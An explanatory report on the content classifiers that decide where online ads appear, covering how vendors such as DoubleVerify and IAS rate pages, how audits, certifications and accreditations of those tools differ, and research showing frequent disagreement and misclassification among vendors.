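# Independent auditing and accreditation of the content classifiers used in advertising

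## How automated tools decide where advertisements may appear

Companies buy a large share of online advertising through automated auctions, and a single campaign can run on many thousands of pages that nobody at the company has looked at. Advertisers instead use content classifiers, programs that assign a web page, video or post to categories or risk levels, to decide where to place or withhold ads. Keeping ads away from content unfit for any advertiser, such as terrorist propaganda, is called brand safety. The ratings also affect which publishers earn money, since advertising pays for much of the journalism and video that people get for free.

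DoubleVerify, one of the main vendors of ratings, measured 9.5 trillion ads in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. That figure includes checks for fraud and visibility as well as for content. The vendors' methods are proprietary, so advertisers and publishers mostly have to trust the ratings. One remedy is an audit, in which an outside body examines a tool against stated criteria and gives a written opinion. The Media Rating Council (MRC), a US industry body that sets standards for media measurement, already accredits some services on that basis. What an auditor could usefully examine depends on how a rating is produced and how it is then used.

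### One article, from crawl to report

Suppose a newspaper publishes a report of a bomb attack at a railway station, with a video at the top of the page and a space for an ad below it.

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages, collects the article. According to Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, the vendor then runs language models and fixed rules over the page's text and metadata (such as the title), gives the article a risk level in each category (such as violence or drugs), and stores the result on its own servers. The vendor does this in advance because the auction for an ad closes within milliseconds, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining brand safety*.

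When a reader opens the page, the newspaper's systems offer the space for sale by sending a bid request, a short message that describes it, to demand-side platforms, the software that bids on behalf of advertisers. Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, a help page for the company's Display & Video 360 platform, describes the check that follows. The platform looks up the page's address in data from Integral Ad Science (IAS), another large vendor, and compares the rating with the advertiser's settings. If the address is new, the platform sends it to IAS, which typically returns a rating within 24 hours, and does not bid until then. Many people may read a report of an attack before its rating arrives, and the newspaper loses cautious advertisers' bids for those visits. Rijo describes blocking unrated pages as optional, so the loss presumably varies by campaign.

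The address in a bid request may also fail to identify the page. *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), a guide from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade body, includes cases in which the bid request carried only the site's domain, although the reader was on a particular article. A buyer who sees only the domain can apply only a site-wide rating.

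The newspaper sees little of this. The common technical format for bid requests has no field for a safety or suitability score, as Rijo notes, and the rating stays inside the buying platform. A publisher that receives fewer bids than usual has no direct way to tell whether a rating was responsible, or which one. The exception is that some publishers have their own ad server ask a vendor for the rating as the page loads, so that it can influence which ad the server picks. This exchange runs through the reader's browser, where outsiders can watch it. Smith and colleagues visited 250 popular news sites and captured ratings this way on 55 of them.

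If an advertiser wins the auction, a second check can take place as the ad loads. The ad carries a tag, a piece of the vendor's code that examines the surrounding page and either reports what it finds or blocks the ad. The tag often has better information than the bidder had, including the page's full address and body, although browsers' privacy settings increasingly hide the address. According to IAB, most blocking happened at this stage, and the advertiser still paid for the space even when a neutral substitute ad filled it.

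The last step is a report to the advertiser on what share of its impressions broke its rules. An impression is one showing of one ad to one user. IAB counted the standard form of these reports among the system's main failures. Vendors reported flagged impressions in aggregate, without an identifier for each, and buying platforms usually kept their logs for no more than seven days, so an advertiser or publisher who doubted a flag could seldom trace it to a page. The flags still matter because buyers use them to steer later bids away from the sellers concerned.

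### Who rates, who pays and who is merely rated

Verification vendors such as DoubleVerify, IAS and Zefr supply many of the ratings. Large platforms such as Google, Meta and Amazon run their own classifiers, as do a few publishers. In DPG Media's *Brand Suitability Controls*, the European news group scans every article before publication, which avoids the delay for breaking news, and lets advertisers use the ratings at no extra charge. This also means that the publisher rates the same articles it sells advertising space on.

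Elsewhere the advertiser pays. DoubleVerify charges a fee for each ad it measures, and if the advertiser buys through a demand-side platform, the platform collects the fee and keeps part of it. For the last quarter of 2025, DoubleVerify (2026) reported $186.1 million in revenue from its two product lines for advertisers and $19.5 million from the supply side, meaning publishers and the companies that sell on their behalf. The average fee over the year works out at about seven cents per thousand ads. The total charge rises with the number of ads measured, and DoubleVerify earns the same fee whether or not its rating is correct, at least until a customer notices an error.

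A publisher cannot avoid being rated by declining to buy a vendor's service. Smith and colleagues note that advertisers can see ratings for a site whether or not the site collects them itself. A newspaper that reports on a bombing may therefore have no contract with the vendor whose rating cuts its income, and no obvious standing to complain.

### Where the categories came from

A scandal in 2017 prompted the common definitions of unfit content. That March, the *Times* of London reported that ads from well-known brands and the British government were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. The government suspended its advertising there (Chapman, 2017, *UK Government pulls all its ads from YouTube*), and Google had to explain itself to ministers. The agency group Havas, which spent about £175 million a year on digital advertising in Britain, some £35 million of it with Google, withdrew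 240 British clients. One of its complaints was that Google would not guarantee to classify content quickly enough, according to *Major Global Ad Agency Pulls UK Clients From Google Websites* (The Algemeiner, 2017). Marks & Spencer, HSBC and McDonald's were among those that followed. By the *Times*'s count, more than 250 advertisers eventually suspended spending.

Google apologised on 20 March. According to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017), the company said in its defence that users uploaded 400 hours of video every minute and that it did not always make the right decision. This described the difficulty fairly, but it gave advertisers no way to know how often Google was wrong.

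In September 2018 the agencies' US trade body, the American Association of Advertising Agencies (4A's), released two documents on the content advertisers might want to avoid. Eight large agency companies had drafted them and then revised them with publishers, platforms and verification vendors. The first, a brand safety floor, listed 13 kinds of content for which advertisers "might choose to adopt a 'never appropriate' position" (4A's, 2018). The second, a suitability framework, divided each category into levels of risk. The MRC incorporated the floor by reference into its own guidance on the same day.

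The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, after a gunman used Facebook to livestream his killings at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GARM published its worldwide framework in September 2020 with 11 categories and added misinformation as a twelfth in 2022. WFA closed GARM in August 2024 after a lawsuit by the social network X, but the categories remain in use. For example, DPG Media built its model on them.

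### Safety and suitability

Each GARM category has a floor and three levels above it. GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* divides terrorism roughly as follows.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Floor (no advertising) | Promotion or advocacy of graphic terrorist activity |
| High risk | Disturbing depictions of attacks; material that calls for a viewer advisory |
| Medium risk | Breaking news and opinion pieces about attacks; dramatic treatment in entertainment |
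| Low risk | News features; educational or scientific treatment |

The first row concerns brand safety, and the other three concern brand suitability, which means keeping ads away from lawful content that a particular advertiser prefers to avoid. Google's *Brand suitability* treats the two as mutually exclusive. A safety filter removes content that no advertiser wants, and suitability settings apply to the rest.

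The report of the station bombing is hard to classify because it shares most of its vocabulary with a terrorist group's own account of the attack. As breaking news, it is medium risk, and each advertiser should decide whether to appear beside it. An airline might well refuse a placement that a bank would accept. If the newspaper adds footage of the explosion, the page may move up to high risk. If it embeds a clip from the bombers' propaganda to explain who they are, the classifier has to judge the page's purpose as well as its contents.

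The definitions sometimes overlap. In the category for death, injury and military conflict, GARM put live-action footage and photographs of military actions on the floor, but rated breaking news coverage of military conflict medium risk. A war photographer's picture on a newspaper's front page fits both. Vendors' scales also do not necessarily match GARM's. According to Google's help page, IAS's "moderate risk" level includes alcohol, tobacco and swimsuits, which are much milder subjects than the conflict news GARM rated medium risk.

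### The page and what is on it

A rating also depends on how much of the page the classifier analyzed. Property-level classification is based on text, keywords or language and applies to a whole site, app or page. Content-level classification rates an individual piece of content using its images, video and audio as well as its text.

A page might have the headline "You won't believe what happened next", two bland sentences and a video of a man being beaten in the street. A property-level tool would pass the page because nothing in the text is objectionable. Detecting the violence requires analysing the video. The bombing report presents a milder version of the same problem, since a tool that analyses only the text cannot detect whether the clip at the top shows a police cordon or the blast.

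Buyers have not always known whether they were getting property-level or content-level verification. The MRC audits property-level vendors under a 2012 guideline, which has no requirements for images, video or audio, and content-level vendors under a 2018 supplement. In *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025), the MRC acknowledges that vendors often marketed property-level services as "brand safety", a term the 2012 guideline never uses. The policy reserves the term for vendors with content-level accreditation, after a six-month grace period. It also requires property-level vendors to disclose when an unrated page inherits its domain's rating.

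### From keyword lists to trained models, and two ways to be wrong

Early tools blocked an ad if a page's address or text contained a word on the advertiser's list. IAB gives two examples of how this goes wrong. A list containing "shooting" blocks ads on an article about a meteor shower with up to 100 shooting stars an hour. A list containing "death" and "drunk driving", if applied only to addresses, allows ads on a report about a woman killed in a fiery crash, because the address contains neither term. One news organisation's representative complained that excluding "shot" blocks ads on the whole sports section.

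Keyword blocklists do the most damage during major news events. In the 2020 protests, some brands kept their ads off pages containing "protest", "George Floyd" and even "black people". In Italy in February 2020, coronavirus coverage tripled the rate at which Vodafone's settings blocked its ads. The company and its vendor added an analysis of meaning to separate negative articles from neutral and positive ones, and exempted some home pages and site sections. Daily blocked impressions promptly fell by 49%, but because the two changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from better classification.

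Vendors have since moved to machine learning, in which a model learns from examples how to sort whole texts, and increasingly images and sound. DoubleVerify combines AI tools with human experts, covers more than 40 languages and offers over 100 categories that advertisers can avoid. Use of such methods has grown enough that the Media Rating Council made the subject a top priority for 2026, according to its *Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement*. The newer models can tell a meteor from a gun, but they still make errors, and Smith and colleagues found that leading vendors frequently disagree about the same news article. The models are also harder to inspect. Anyone with a keyword list can work out why it blocked a page, but the practical way to check a trained model is to run many articles through it and count the mistakes.

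Those mistakes affect different people. A false negative, unsafe content that the classifier fails to flag, affects the advertiser, which has paid for a placement it did not want and may have damaged its reputation. The extent of the damage is uncertain. Among the studies that Smith and colleagues review, one found that ads before "unsafe" YouTube videos worked as well as any others, while others found harm to both the ad and the brand. In a survey of over 200 decision makers at companies with advertising budgets above $10 million, more than 80% were concerned about brand safety, and they indicated that they would pay a premium of nearly 50% to guarantee it.

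A false positive is acceptable content that was blocked because the classifier flagged it. The advertiser loses some reach, which it can usually buy elsewhere, and the publisher loses the sale. CHEQ, an ad verification company, estimated that overcautious keyword blocking cost US news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, when they earned $12 billion from digital advertising. CHEQ had an interest in making keyword lists look bad, so the figure is better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate than as a measurement.

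For a given model, a stricter threshold lets through fewer unwanted placements but blocks more acceptable ones. The IAB advised buyers to accept overblocking where a mistake could bring a fine, as with alcohol ads on children's content, and otherwise to tolerate a few unwanted placements to preserve reach. The advertiser and its vendor set the threshold, although publishers also have a stake in it.

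## What an audit, a certificate and an accreditation each attest

Vendors mostly answer doubts about these mistakes by pointing to outside approval. IAS, for example, holds two certificates and an accreditation. One certificate is under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the other is from the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a non-profit auditor. The accreditation is from the MRC. An outside body examined the company before granting each one, but the examinations covered quite different things.

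### The three terms

An audit ends in a written opinion or finding, and a decision on certification may follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify companies, so an "ISO certified" company got its certificate from another firm.

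Accreditation has two meanings. In the international standards, it is one level above certification: an accreditation body approves the certifiers and testing laboratories. The formal definition, which Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces, requires them to demonstrate "competence, impartiality and consistent operation". For example, the American accreditation body ANAB has accredited BSI, a British certifier, to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The companies that BSI certifies are not themselves accredited.

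Each type of body has its own standard. The first row follows ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, and the last follows a statement by ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditors.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What meeting it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The body can competently and impartially approve certifiers and laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | The certifier can judge how an organisation runs itself |
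| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | The certifier can judge whether a product meets its requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The laboratory is technically competent within a defined scope |

In advertising, by contrast, the MRC accredits the measurement service itself, which in ISO's terms is closer to certification. The difference in terminology is probably historical. The MRC began vetting American broadcast ratings in the 1960s, long before ISO/IEC 17011 existed, and because it makes the decision itself, it has not needed a separate word for approving certifiers.

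Vendors now mix the two vocabularies in their press releases. IAS (2026) calls itself the only ad verification provider with "accredited ISO 42001 certification". Here "accredited" describes the certifier, Schellman, but a media buyer used to MRC accreditation could easily take it for approval of IAS's measurements. The word is still informative, because ISO doesn't require certifiers to be accredited. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains that a buyer can look up a certificate in IAF CertSearch, a database that holds only accredited ones.

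### Process, performance and claims

What the auditor examined matters more. ISO lists products, processes, systems and claims among the things an outside body can assess. Audits of a content classifier therefore fall into roughly three kinds.

- A process audit checks whether the company follows its documented procedures.
- A performance audit checks whether the tool reaches a stated accuracy. The auditor has to run the tool on content for which there are reference labels, meaning human judgments treated as correct.
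- A claim audit checks whether a public statement is true. For example, Google publishes an Advertiser Safety Error Rate for YouTube, and its MRC accreditation covers that metric.

A vendor's claim about its classifier can be accurate even if the classifier is poor. If the vendor publishes an error rate of 8% and the auditor also finds 8%, the claim passes, even if a buyer would consider that rate too high.

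A tool can also pass a process audit and fail a performance audit. Suppose a vendor's manual requires two trained reviewers to re-rate 500 randomly chosen pages every week, with a supervisor settling disagreements. Engineers must retrain the model if the reviewers overrule it on more than 3% of pages. The auditor pulls a year of records and passes the vendor on process, because all 52 reviews were signed and on time and the reviewers overruled the model on only about 1% of pages.

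However, the manual lets reviewers work from the text that the crawler extracted, because this is faster than opening each page. Neither the reviewers nor the model sees any video. A second auditor tests the model on 10,000 pages, 200 of which contain footage of real violence, and pays people to watch the footage. The model flags the 50 violent pages whose text reveals the violence and passes the other 150. It also flags 100 harmless pages. It therefore misses three quarters of the unsafe pages but classifies 97.5% of all pages correctly, because most pages are harmless.

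Nobody broke a rule, and repeating the process audit annually would give the same result. A more perceptive auditor might have objected to the manual, but only if the audit criteria covered what reviewers look at.

Process audits are still useful because a performance test applies to one version of a model on one set of pages, and vendors update their models often. Good procedures give some reason to expect that the next version will be no worse. Product certification can combine process audits with performance tests. One system described by ISO (2004) starts with testing samples of the product and assessing the maker's quality system, then continues with testing samples from the factory or the open market. For a classifier, the equivalent of open-market samples would be pages drawn from live advertising traffic.

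### How much checking stands behind an opinion

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, which require different amounts of work. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that, for example, a vendor's published error rate is correct in all material respects. This is a high standard but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mainly conducting interviews and checking that the figures look plausible, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the rate is wrong.

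In the example above, reasonable assurance about the error rate would probably mean re-rating a sample of pages. Limited assurance might mean asking how the vendor calculated the rate and comparing it with last year's. But a higher level of assurance does not widen what the audit covers, so an auditor can have excellent evidence that the weekly reviews took place and still have none about the videos.

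The weakest form of attestation is self-attestation, in which a company declares its own compliance. In independent validation, an outside auditor checks that compliance. In 2022, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that certifies advertising companies, let companies seek its anti-fraud seal by either method. In 2026 it issued 307 seals to 196 companies across four programmes, according to TechIntelPro's *TAG Awards 307 Certifications to 196 Companies in 2026* (2026). Independent audits accounted for 74% of the seals, according to BriefGlance's *Ad Industry's Watchdog Certifies 196 Firms Amid Rising Digital Threats*, so about 80 presumably relied on self-attestation.

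### Vendors' answers, published on trust

CESP, a French body that audits audience measurement, publishes grids that compare verification vendors question by question. CESP states in *Mesure de la Brand Safety et de la Brand Suitability*, updated in February 2024, that it relies on trust in the information the vendors supply, so the grids are self-attestation rather than audit results.

When asked about the limits of its page analysis, IAS answered "None". Moat, an Oracle service that has since closed, gave a very long list. Its crawler did not run JavaScript, so it could miss text loaded that way; it might rate a paywalled article on the opening snippet alone; and it could misread pages in mixed languages. Moat looks the worst because it disclosed the most, but the grid contains no evidence that its tool had more blind spots than the other vendors' tools.

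Vendors were also asked how they evaluate the accuracy of their ratings. DoubleVerify described an engine with over 200,000 concepts and 5.3 million rules, and manual re-review of high-priority sites, but gave no error rate. A buyer can use the grids to learn what vendors say they cover and to draft questions. CESP recorded that no solution then held accreditation under the 2018 content-level standard.

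### Certificates for how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and controls an organisation uses to run its AI. The requirements cover areas such as risk management, data quality monitoring and human oversight. Certifiers of such systems usually warn clients not to overstate what the certificate covers. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, tells clients certified for other management systems that the mark covers "your management system, not your products".

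IAS's certificate also covers a limited range of products. When Schellman recertified the company in February 2026, the stated scope was IAS's use of AI in two product lines, Quality Attention and Ad Fraud. The announcement does not mention brand safety classification. A buyer can infer that an accredited certifier found an orderly system for managing AI in those two product lines. The certificate does not show how well IAS distinguishes a news report from propaganda, or how it manages the model that does so.

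A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), governs the certifiers. Published in July 2025, it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1. It covers auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the use of certification marks, and a mandatory annex deals with how long an audit should take. This should make it harder to sell a certificate after a cursory visit, but the auditor still examines a management system. Certifiers can also build ISO/IEC 42006 into schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. This is more promising for classifiers because such a scheme could include an accuracy test, though someone would have to write the test.

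AAM's Ethical AI certification covers a similar subject but was designed for the media industry. Its framework has eight parts, including disclosure, human oversight, bias and staff training. AAM relies largely on documents. It reads the company's AI policies and training records, checks the job description and organisation chart to confirm who is responsible for AI disclosure, and looks at samples of AI-generated content for the required labels. On bias, it checks whether companies that train or modify models have controls in place, but the framework sets no threshold for how well those controls must work.

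IAS was the first company to pass, in July 2025, and its audit went somewhat further. According to AAM's *Integral Ad Science Receives Industry’s First Ethical AI Certification* (2025), the auditors also checked at product level that IAS's methods were valid and that quality controls covered its data and its models' performance. This is more relevant than a review of policies, but the announcement does not give an accuracy figure or identify the products examined. IAS's chief compliance officer, Kevin Alvero, said in AAM's *Setting the Standard for Responsible AI* (2025) that certification "creates the highest level of confidence in our products". That seems too strong, though a buyer may infer that IAS has controls on its AI and that an outsider found them in use.

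AAM's guide for applicants refers to an "unqualified opinion", meaning one without reservations, but does not specify whether the assurance is reasonable or limited. AAM helps applicants fix gaps before it decides, and it names only those that pass. A company it does not name may have failed, may still be fixing gaps or may never have applied.

Editor & Publisher, a trade magazine, became the first publisher certified under the programme in September 2026, when AAM (2026) verified its "policies and procedures". On 29 October ABC, a British media auditor, announced a partnership with AAM to help organisations demonstrate responsible AI practices through the certification. British buyers will presumably see more of these seals, and unless the framework changes, they should interpret them as they would the American ones.

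### A company seal with some product testing

Of these schemes, TAG's Brand Safety Certified programme comes closest to examining the classifiers themselves. Its *Brand Safety Certified Guidelines* (2024) require independent validation by a TAG-approved auditor. Companies must also sign binding attestations, review their own compliance every quarter and renew the seal each year.

The seal applies to a whole company in a named country or region, and the requirements depend on the company's role. An advertiser, publisher or buying platform must protect all the transactions it handles, but it can do this with lists of permitted or excluded sites instead of a classifier. The auditor mostly examines contracts, policies and demonstrations that the lists or tools are switched on, so a platform with good procedures may be certified even if its classifier performs badly.

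Classifier vendors face different requirements. They must disclose how they rate text, images, video and audio, how often they re-rate content, and where they cannot rate it. They also need an objective process for reviewing complaints, including those from publishers, that they wrongly classified content as unsafe. The auditor then tests "the efficacy of disclosed capabilities". This is a kind of performance audit, but TAG sets no maximum error rate, so the guidelines don't specify how well a tool must perform to pass.

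The results are also private. ABC audited 70% of the companies that received the brand safety seal in the 2026 round, according to 4rfv's *ABC Clients Recognised In Latest TAG Certification Announcement* (2026). ABC's *Demonstrate your credentials with a TAG Brand Safety audit* describes testing how well each vendor's product blocks and reports misplaced ads, but the report goes only to the client and TAG. Clients first get a consultation and recommendations, and ABC says in *How to achieve your independently validated TAG Seal* that it does not take "a pass or fail approach". Fixing problems before an audit is sensible, but it makes the seal a poor way to rank vendors. A buyer may infer from the seal that the vendor disclosed its methods and that an auditor tested them, but would have to ask the vendor for the report to learn how they performed.

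TAG has already drawn criticism over the gap between certified procedures and results. A US Senate (2025) letter to TAG from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal cites reporting by the research firm Adalytics that at least nine TAG-certified vendors took part in placing ads on imgbb.com, a website known since 2021 to have hosted child sexual abuse material. The senators accused TAG of failing to enforce its standards. They also pointed out that the guidelines prohibit ads on certain content but do not address sites that engage in illegal activity.

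These are allegations, and they concern companies across the ad business, so they do not establish that nine classifiers failed. The seal is compatible with a company having ignored its own procedures, as some of these may have, or having followed them with a tool or list that treated the site as acceptable, as others may have.

TAG's early anti-piracy scheme was meant to be more informative. As AdExchanger described it, independent evaluators were to give each vendor an accuracy percentage, and DoubleVerify and IAS both intended to take part. The 2024 guidelines don't require an accuracy percentage for piracy or brand safety.

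## How often the classifiers err and disagree

Vendors can hold all of these certificates without publishing an error rate for web pages, so most evidence of mistakes comes from outsiders, who can rarely run a classifier on pages they choose. IAS offered a public demonstration tool in 2020, but it allegedly went offline the day after a non-profit published findings from it, according to *“AI” brand safety technology*, an August 2024 report by Adalytics, a firm that investigates where ads appear. Researchers have mostly had to capture ratings as they pass through a browser, or look for ads on pages where few advertisers would want them.

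### Three vendors, the same articles

Smith and colleagues captured the ratings that DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle gave news articles on sites that load a vendor's rating along with the page. The page's code includes the rating in its request to Google's ad server, and a tool called Forbes Ad Inspector can display it. They found ratings on 55 popular sites, added four sites from a publisher that asked to remain anonymous, and dropped eight that were not in English or always redirected to a subscription page. For most of the remaining 51 sites, they took about 100 recent articles from Google News.

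The researchers' crawler retrieved ad data from 4,352 articles, of which 3,219 had a rating from at least one vendor. Many of the ratings were numeric codes, which the researchers decoded with access provided by a demand-side platform.

The vendors report results differently. Oracle gave each article an overall verdict of safe or unsafe. DoubleVerify adds a general code if it finds any category of concern. IAS usually gives no overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS flagged it in any category, however mildly.

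On this basis, at least one vendor marked 1,416 of the 3,219 articles (43.99%) as unsafe. The share was 52% on general news sites and 33% on specialist sites, such as those covering finance. IAS flagged 54% of the articles it rated, DoubleVerify 36% and Oracle 22%. IAS flagged every sampled article from the *Daily Mail*'s site and none from investors.com.

Only 672 articles had ratings from more than one vendor. The vendors disagreed on 22.98% of the 583 articles with two ratings and on 41.57% of the 89 with three.

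| Vendors compared | Articles | Conflicting verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14.1% | 0.53 |
| Oracle and IAS | 329 | 29.8% | 0.42 |
| IAS and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37.2% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 41.6% | 0.35 |

The percentages alone can mislead, because two vendors that pass nearly everything will seldom conflict, even if they flag entirely different articles. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. IAS and DoubleVerify conflicted on 37% of the articles they both rated. Assigning the same verdicts at random would have produced conflicts on about 46%, so their alpha is only 0.19. The usual standard for reliable ratings is 0.8, and the minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.67, which no pair of vendors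 reached.

Many advertisers care more about particular categories than about an overall verdict. A brewer, for instance, may mainly want to avoid reports of drunk driving. Smith and colleagues therefore compared ratings category by category. They matched categories only where the meaning seemed unambiguous, so they did not pair IAS's "drugs" with DoubleVerify's "drug abuse", and they ignored differences in risk level. At least one vendor had flagged the article in 369 comparisons, and the vendors conflicted in 231 of those (62.6%). Hate speech was among the worst categories, with Oracle and IAS conflicting in 27 of 31 comparisons. Agreement passed the 0.67 minimum in only two cases, Oracle and DoubleVerify on terrorism (based on 12 flagged articles) and IAS and DoubleVerify on crime (based on 7).

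### How much of the disagreement is error

If every article had a single correct verdict, one vendor would have to be wrong whenever two conflict, so conflicts on 23% of articles would mean that the two vendors' error rates average at least 11.5%. The true rate could be much higher, because vendors can also agree on the wrong answer.

However, the vendors based their overall verdicts on different sets of categories. IAS rated articles in 29 categories, DoubleVerify in 17 and Oracle in 10. IAS's list included politics, protests and pop culture, and DoubleVerify's included celebrity gossip. IAS could rate an election report "unsafe" and Oracle could rate it safe without either making a mistake. Most of these categories concern brand suitability, so the 43.99% figure is roughly the share of articles that an advertiser would avoid if it used all three vendors and objected to everything on their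 lists, not the share that would be wrongly blocked.

Differences in strictness do not explain all of the disagreement between IAS and Oracle. IAS passed 21 articles that Oracle marked as unsafe. If IAS simply had a longer list and a lower threshold, it should have flagged nearly everything that Oracle flagged.

The category comparisons are fairer, but their 62.6% conflict rate sounds worse than it is and can't be read as an error rate, because it leaves out every article that both vendors passed. Suppose that 10 of 400 articles contain hate speech. Each of two vendors finds 8 of the 10, with 6 in common, and each wrongly flags 4 harmless articles that the other passes. Between them they flag 18 articles and agree on only 6, a conflict rate of 67%, although each vendor has classified 98.5% of the articles correctly. Publishers would still have reason to complain, since a third of each vendor's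 flags would be wrong.

The articles that the researchers read themselves provide better evidence of error. IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung's Galaxy phones as high risk for drugs. Oracle flagged a *New Yorker* article about Black identity as crime. DoubleVerify did not flag an article on exploding pagers in Lebanon for death and injury, although the article reported 9 dead and 2,750 injured. These are plain mistakes, and they include both false flags and missed ones, but the researchers checked only some of the articles, so the examples do not establish an error rate.

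IAS's ratings also conflicted with each other. It rates articles separately for "adult" and "sexual content". Of the 179 articles it flagged in at least one of these categories, it passed 155 in the other. It did the same with 44 of the 46 articles it flagged in at least one of its two drug categories. Some of this may be reasonable, as a report of a rape trial is about a sexual crime without being adult entertainment. It is harder to justify IAS's rating of an article about plans for a highway in Arizona as medium risk for adult content. An advertiser that selects one category and assumes it covers the other could get quite different results from what it intended.

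The sample also has weaknesses. Oracle has since left the business, so only one of the three pairs, DoubleVerify and IAS, is still current. That comparison rests on 94 articles, all from forbes.com, a business magazine's site that may not be typical of news. The researchers could see ratings only where publishers chose to load them, and those publishers may differ from the rest, perhaps because they already suspected a problem. The study covers English-language articles, and the researchers describe the tools as focused mainly on text, so it reveals little about video. One author works for DeepSee.io, a company that classifies websites.

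I would still take the low alphas seriously as evidence that the ratings are not interchangeable.

An advertiser can limit the damage by settling on one vendor, but publishers don't have that option because different advertisers use different vendors. An article that one vendor passes may still lose bids because another rejects it.

### Ads on extreme pages

A multinational company asked Adalytics to review its ad placements after its agency, buying platform and verification vendor had all told it that its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Adalytics found the company's ads on pages with obscene titles, then searched for more cases. Marketers from several large brands picked out pages they would consider unsafe, many with racist or sexually explicit titles. Most of the pages were on Fandom, a site where users write encyclopedias about games, films and other subjects.

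The investigators found that the code of some ads on these pages contained text that appeared to record a charge for brand safety services from DoubleVerify or IAS. For example, an ad for the writing tool Grammarly ran on a page that repeated a racial slur 5,861 times, and the ad's code appeared to record a charge for IAS's service.

They also captured the ratings that IAS's server sent to the pages. IAS gave the lowest possible risk level in all seven categories to a page whose title was a racial slur in decorative lettering, and to another titled with the term for sexual images of children. It did rate at least one sexually explicit page as high risk. In archived copies of ordinary pages, IAS rated articles about pumpkin spice lattes and motorcycle helmets as medium risk for alcohol, and a CNN report on a space capsule as high risk for adult content. The *Washington Post*'s home page had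 a medium violence rating at least once in ten of the twelve months from April 2023. That rating is defensible, because a newspaper's front page usually reports some violence.

DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) rejected Adalytics's findings. An advertiser can put a publisher such as Fandom on an exceptions list, which overrides the page's rating, or can choose to monitor bad placements without blocking them. DoubleVerify said one advertiser named in the report used monitoring without blocking for most of its campaigns. It also said the tags in the screenshots it received belonged to its services for publishers and were unrelated to the advertisers. DoubleVerify accused Adalytics of manufacturing its results by searching for racist terms, and said its own classifications of all the content shared with it were accurate.

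The point about settings is valid, because an ad on an unsafe page does not prove that the classifier failed, and even a charge for brand safety does not show what the advertiser told the vendor to block. But the apparent charges were in the ads' own code, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that only publishers' tags were involved. DoubleVerify's reply does not include its ratings of the pages, which could have helped settle the matter.

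Client settings also cannot explain the ratings from IAS's server, since they affect where ads run and not how IAS rates a page. Smith and colleagues report that the lowest risk level is IAS's default value, and Rijo notes that a page no crawler has visited has no score. If IAS returns the default for pages it has not analysed, some of these ratings may reflect missing coverage rather than bad judgment. A publisher or advertiser could not tell from the rating whether IAS had analysed the page.

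Searching for the worst pages is a sensible way to find out whether gross errors occur, but it cannot show how common they are. Adalytics described its data as a convenience sample, made no claim about the vendors' accuracy and acknowledged that such placements might be a small percentage of the total. IAS's website at the time advertised that the company was 42% more accurate than the next best provider at classifying online content, but that comparison does not give the actual error rate either.

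Adalytics' February 2025 report covered the ads on imgbb.com that the senators raised with TAG. Image-hosting sites are hard for classifiers to judge because their pages contain little text. A property-level tool would have had little information beyond the site's reputation, which should have been enough in this case.

### Reddit posts and influencers

*Balancing Brand Safety and User Engagement in a Two-Sided Market* (Vargo, Hopp and Agarwal, 2024) compared Reddit's own brand safety ratings with scores from Perspective, an automated tool that estimates how toxic a text is. According to a summary by Smith and colleagues, the study found signs of misclassification, particularly on high-traffic forums, where potential ad revenue may have influenced the ratings. This matters for auditing because platforms that rate their own content, as Reddit does, earn more by passing a popular forum than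 by flagging it.

However, this comparison relied on another classifier, Perspective, which measures toxicity rather than brand safety. A courteous discussion of drug use might score low for toxicity and still be unsuitable for many advertisers. Other researchers have also found errors in Perspective, which unfairly penalised posts by LGBTQ influencers. A mismatch with Perspective therefore doesn't prove that Reddit's rating was wrong, but it is a reason to have people read the posts.

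Bishop's *Influencer Management Tools* (2021) examined software that helps advertisers choose which social media personalities to pay. One tool calculated a "family friendly" rating from a list of keywords that included "gay" and "queer", so it systematically marked down LGBTQ creators. This was one tool with a crude method, and a trained model might not repeat the error. But it shows that wrongful blocking can mainly affect one group of people, which an average error rate would hide. Smith and colleagues had too few relevant articles to test whether the rating of the *New Yorker* piece was part of such a pattern.

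### AI-written pages and the checks they passed

A more recent worry is "AI slop", low-value pages that AI mass-produces with little or no human input to earn advertising money. In July 2026, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, and TAG estimated that these pages received between 1.3% and 2.4% of what advertisers spent through automated auctions and deals on the open web (TAG, 2026).

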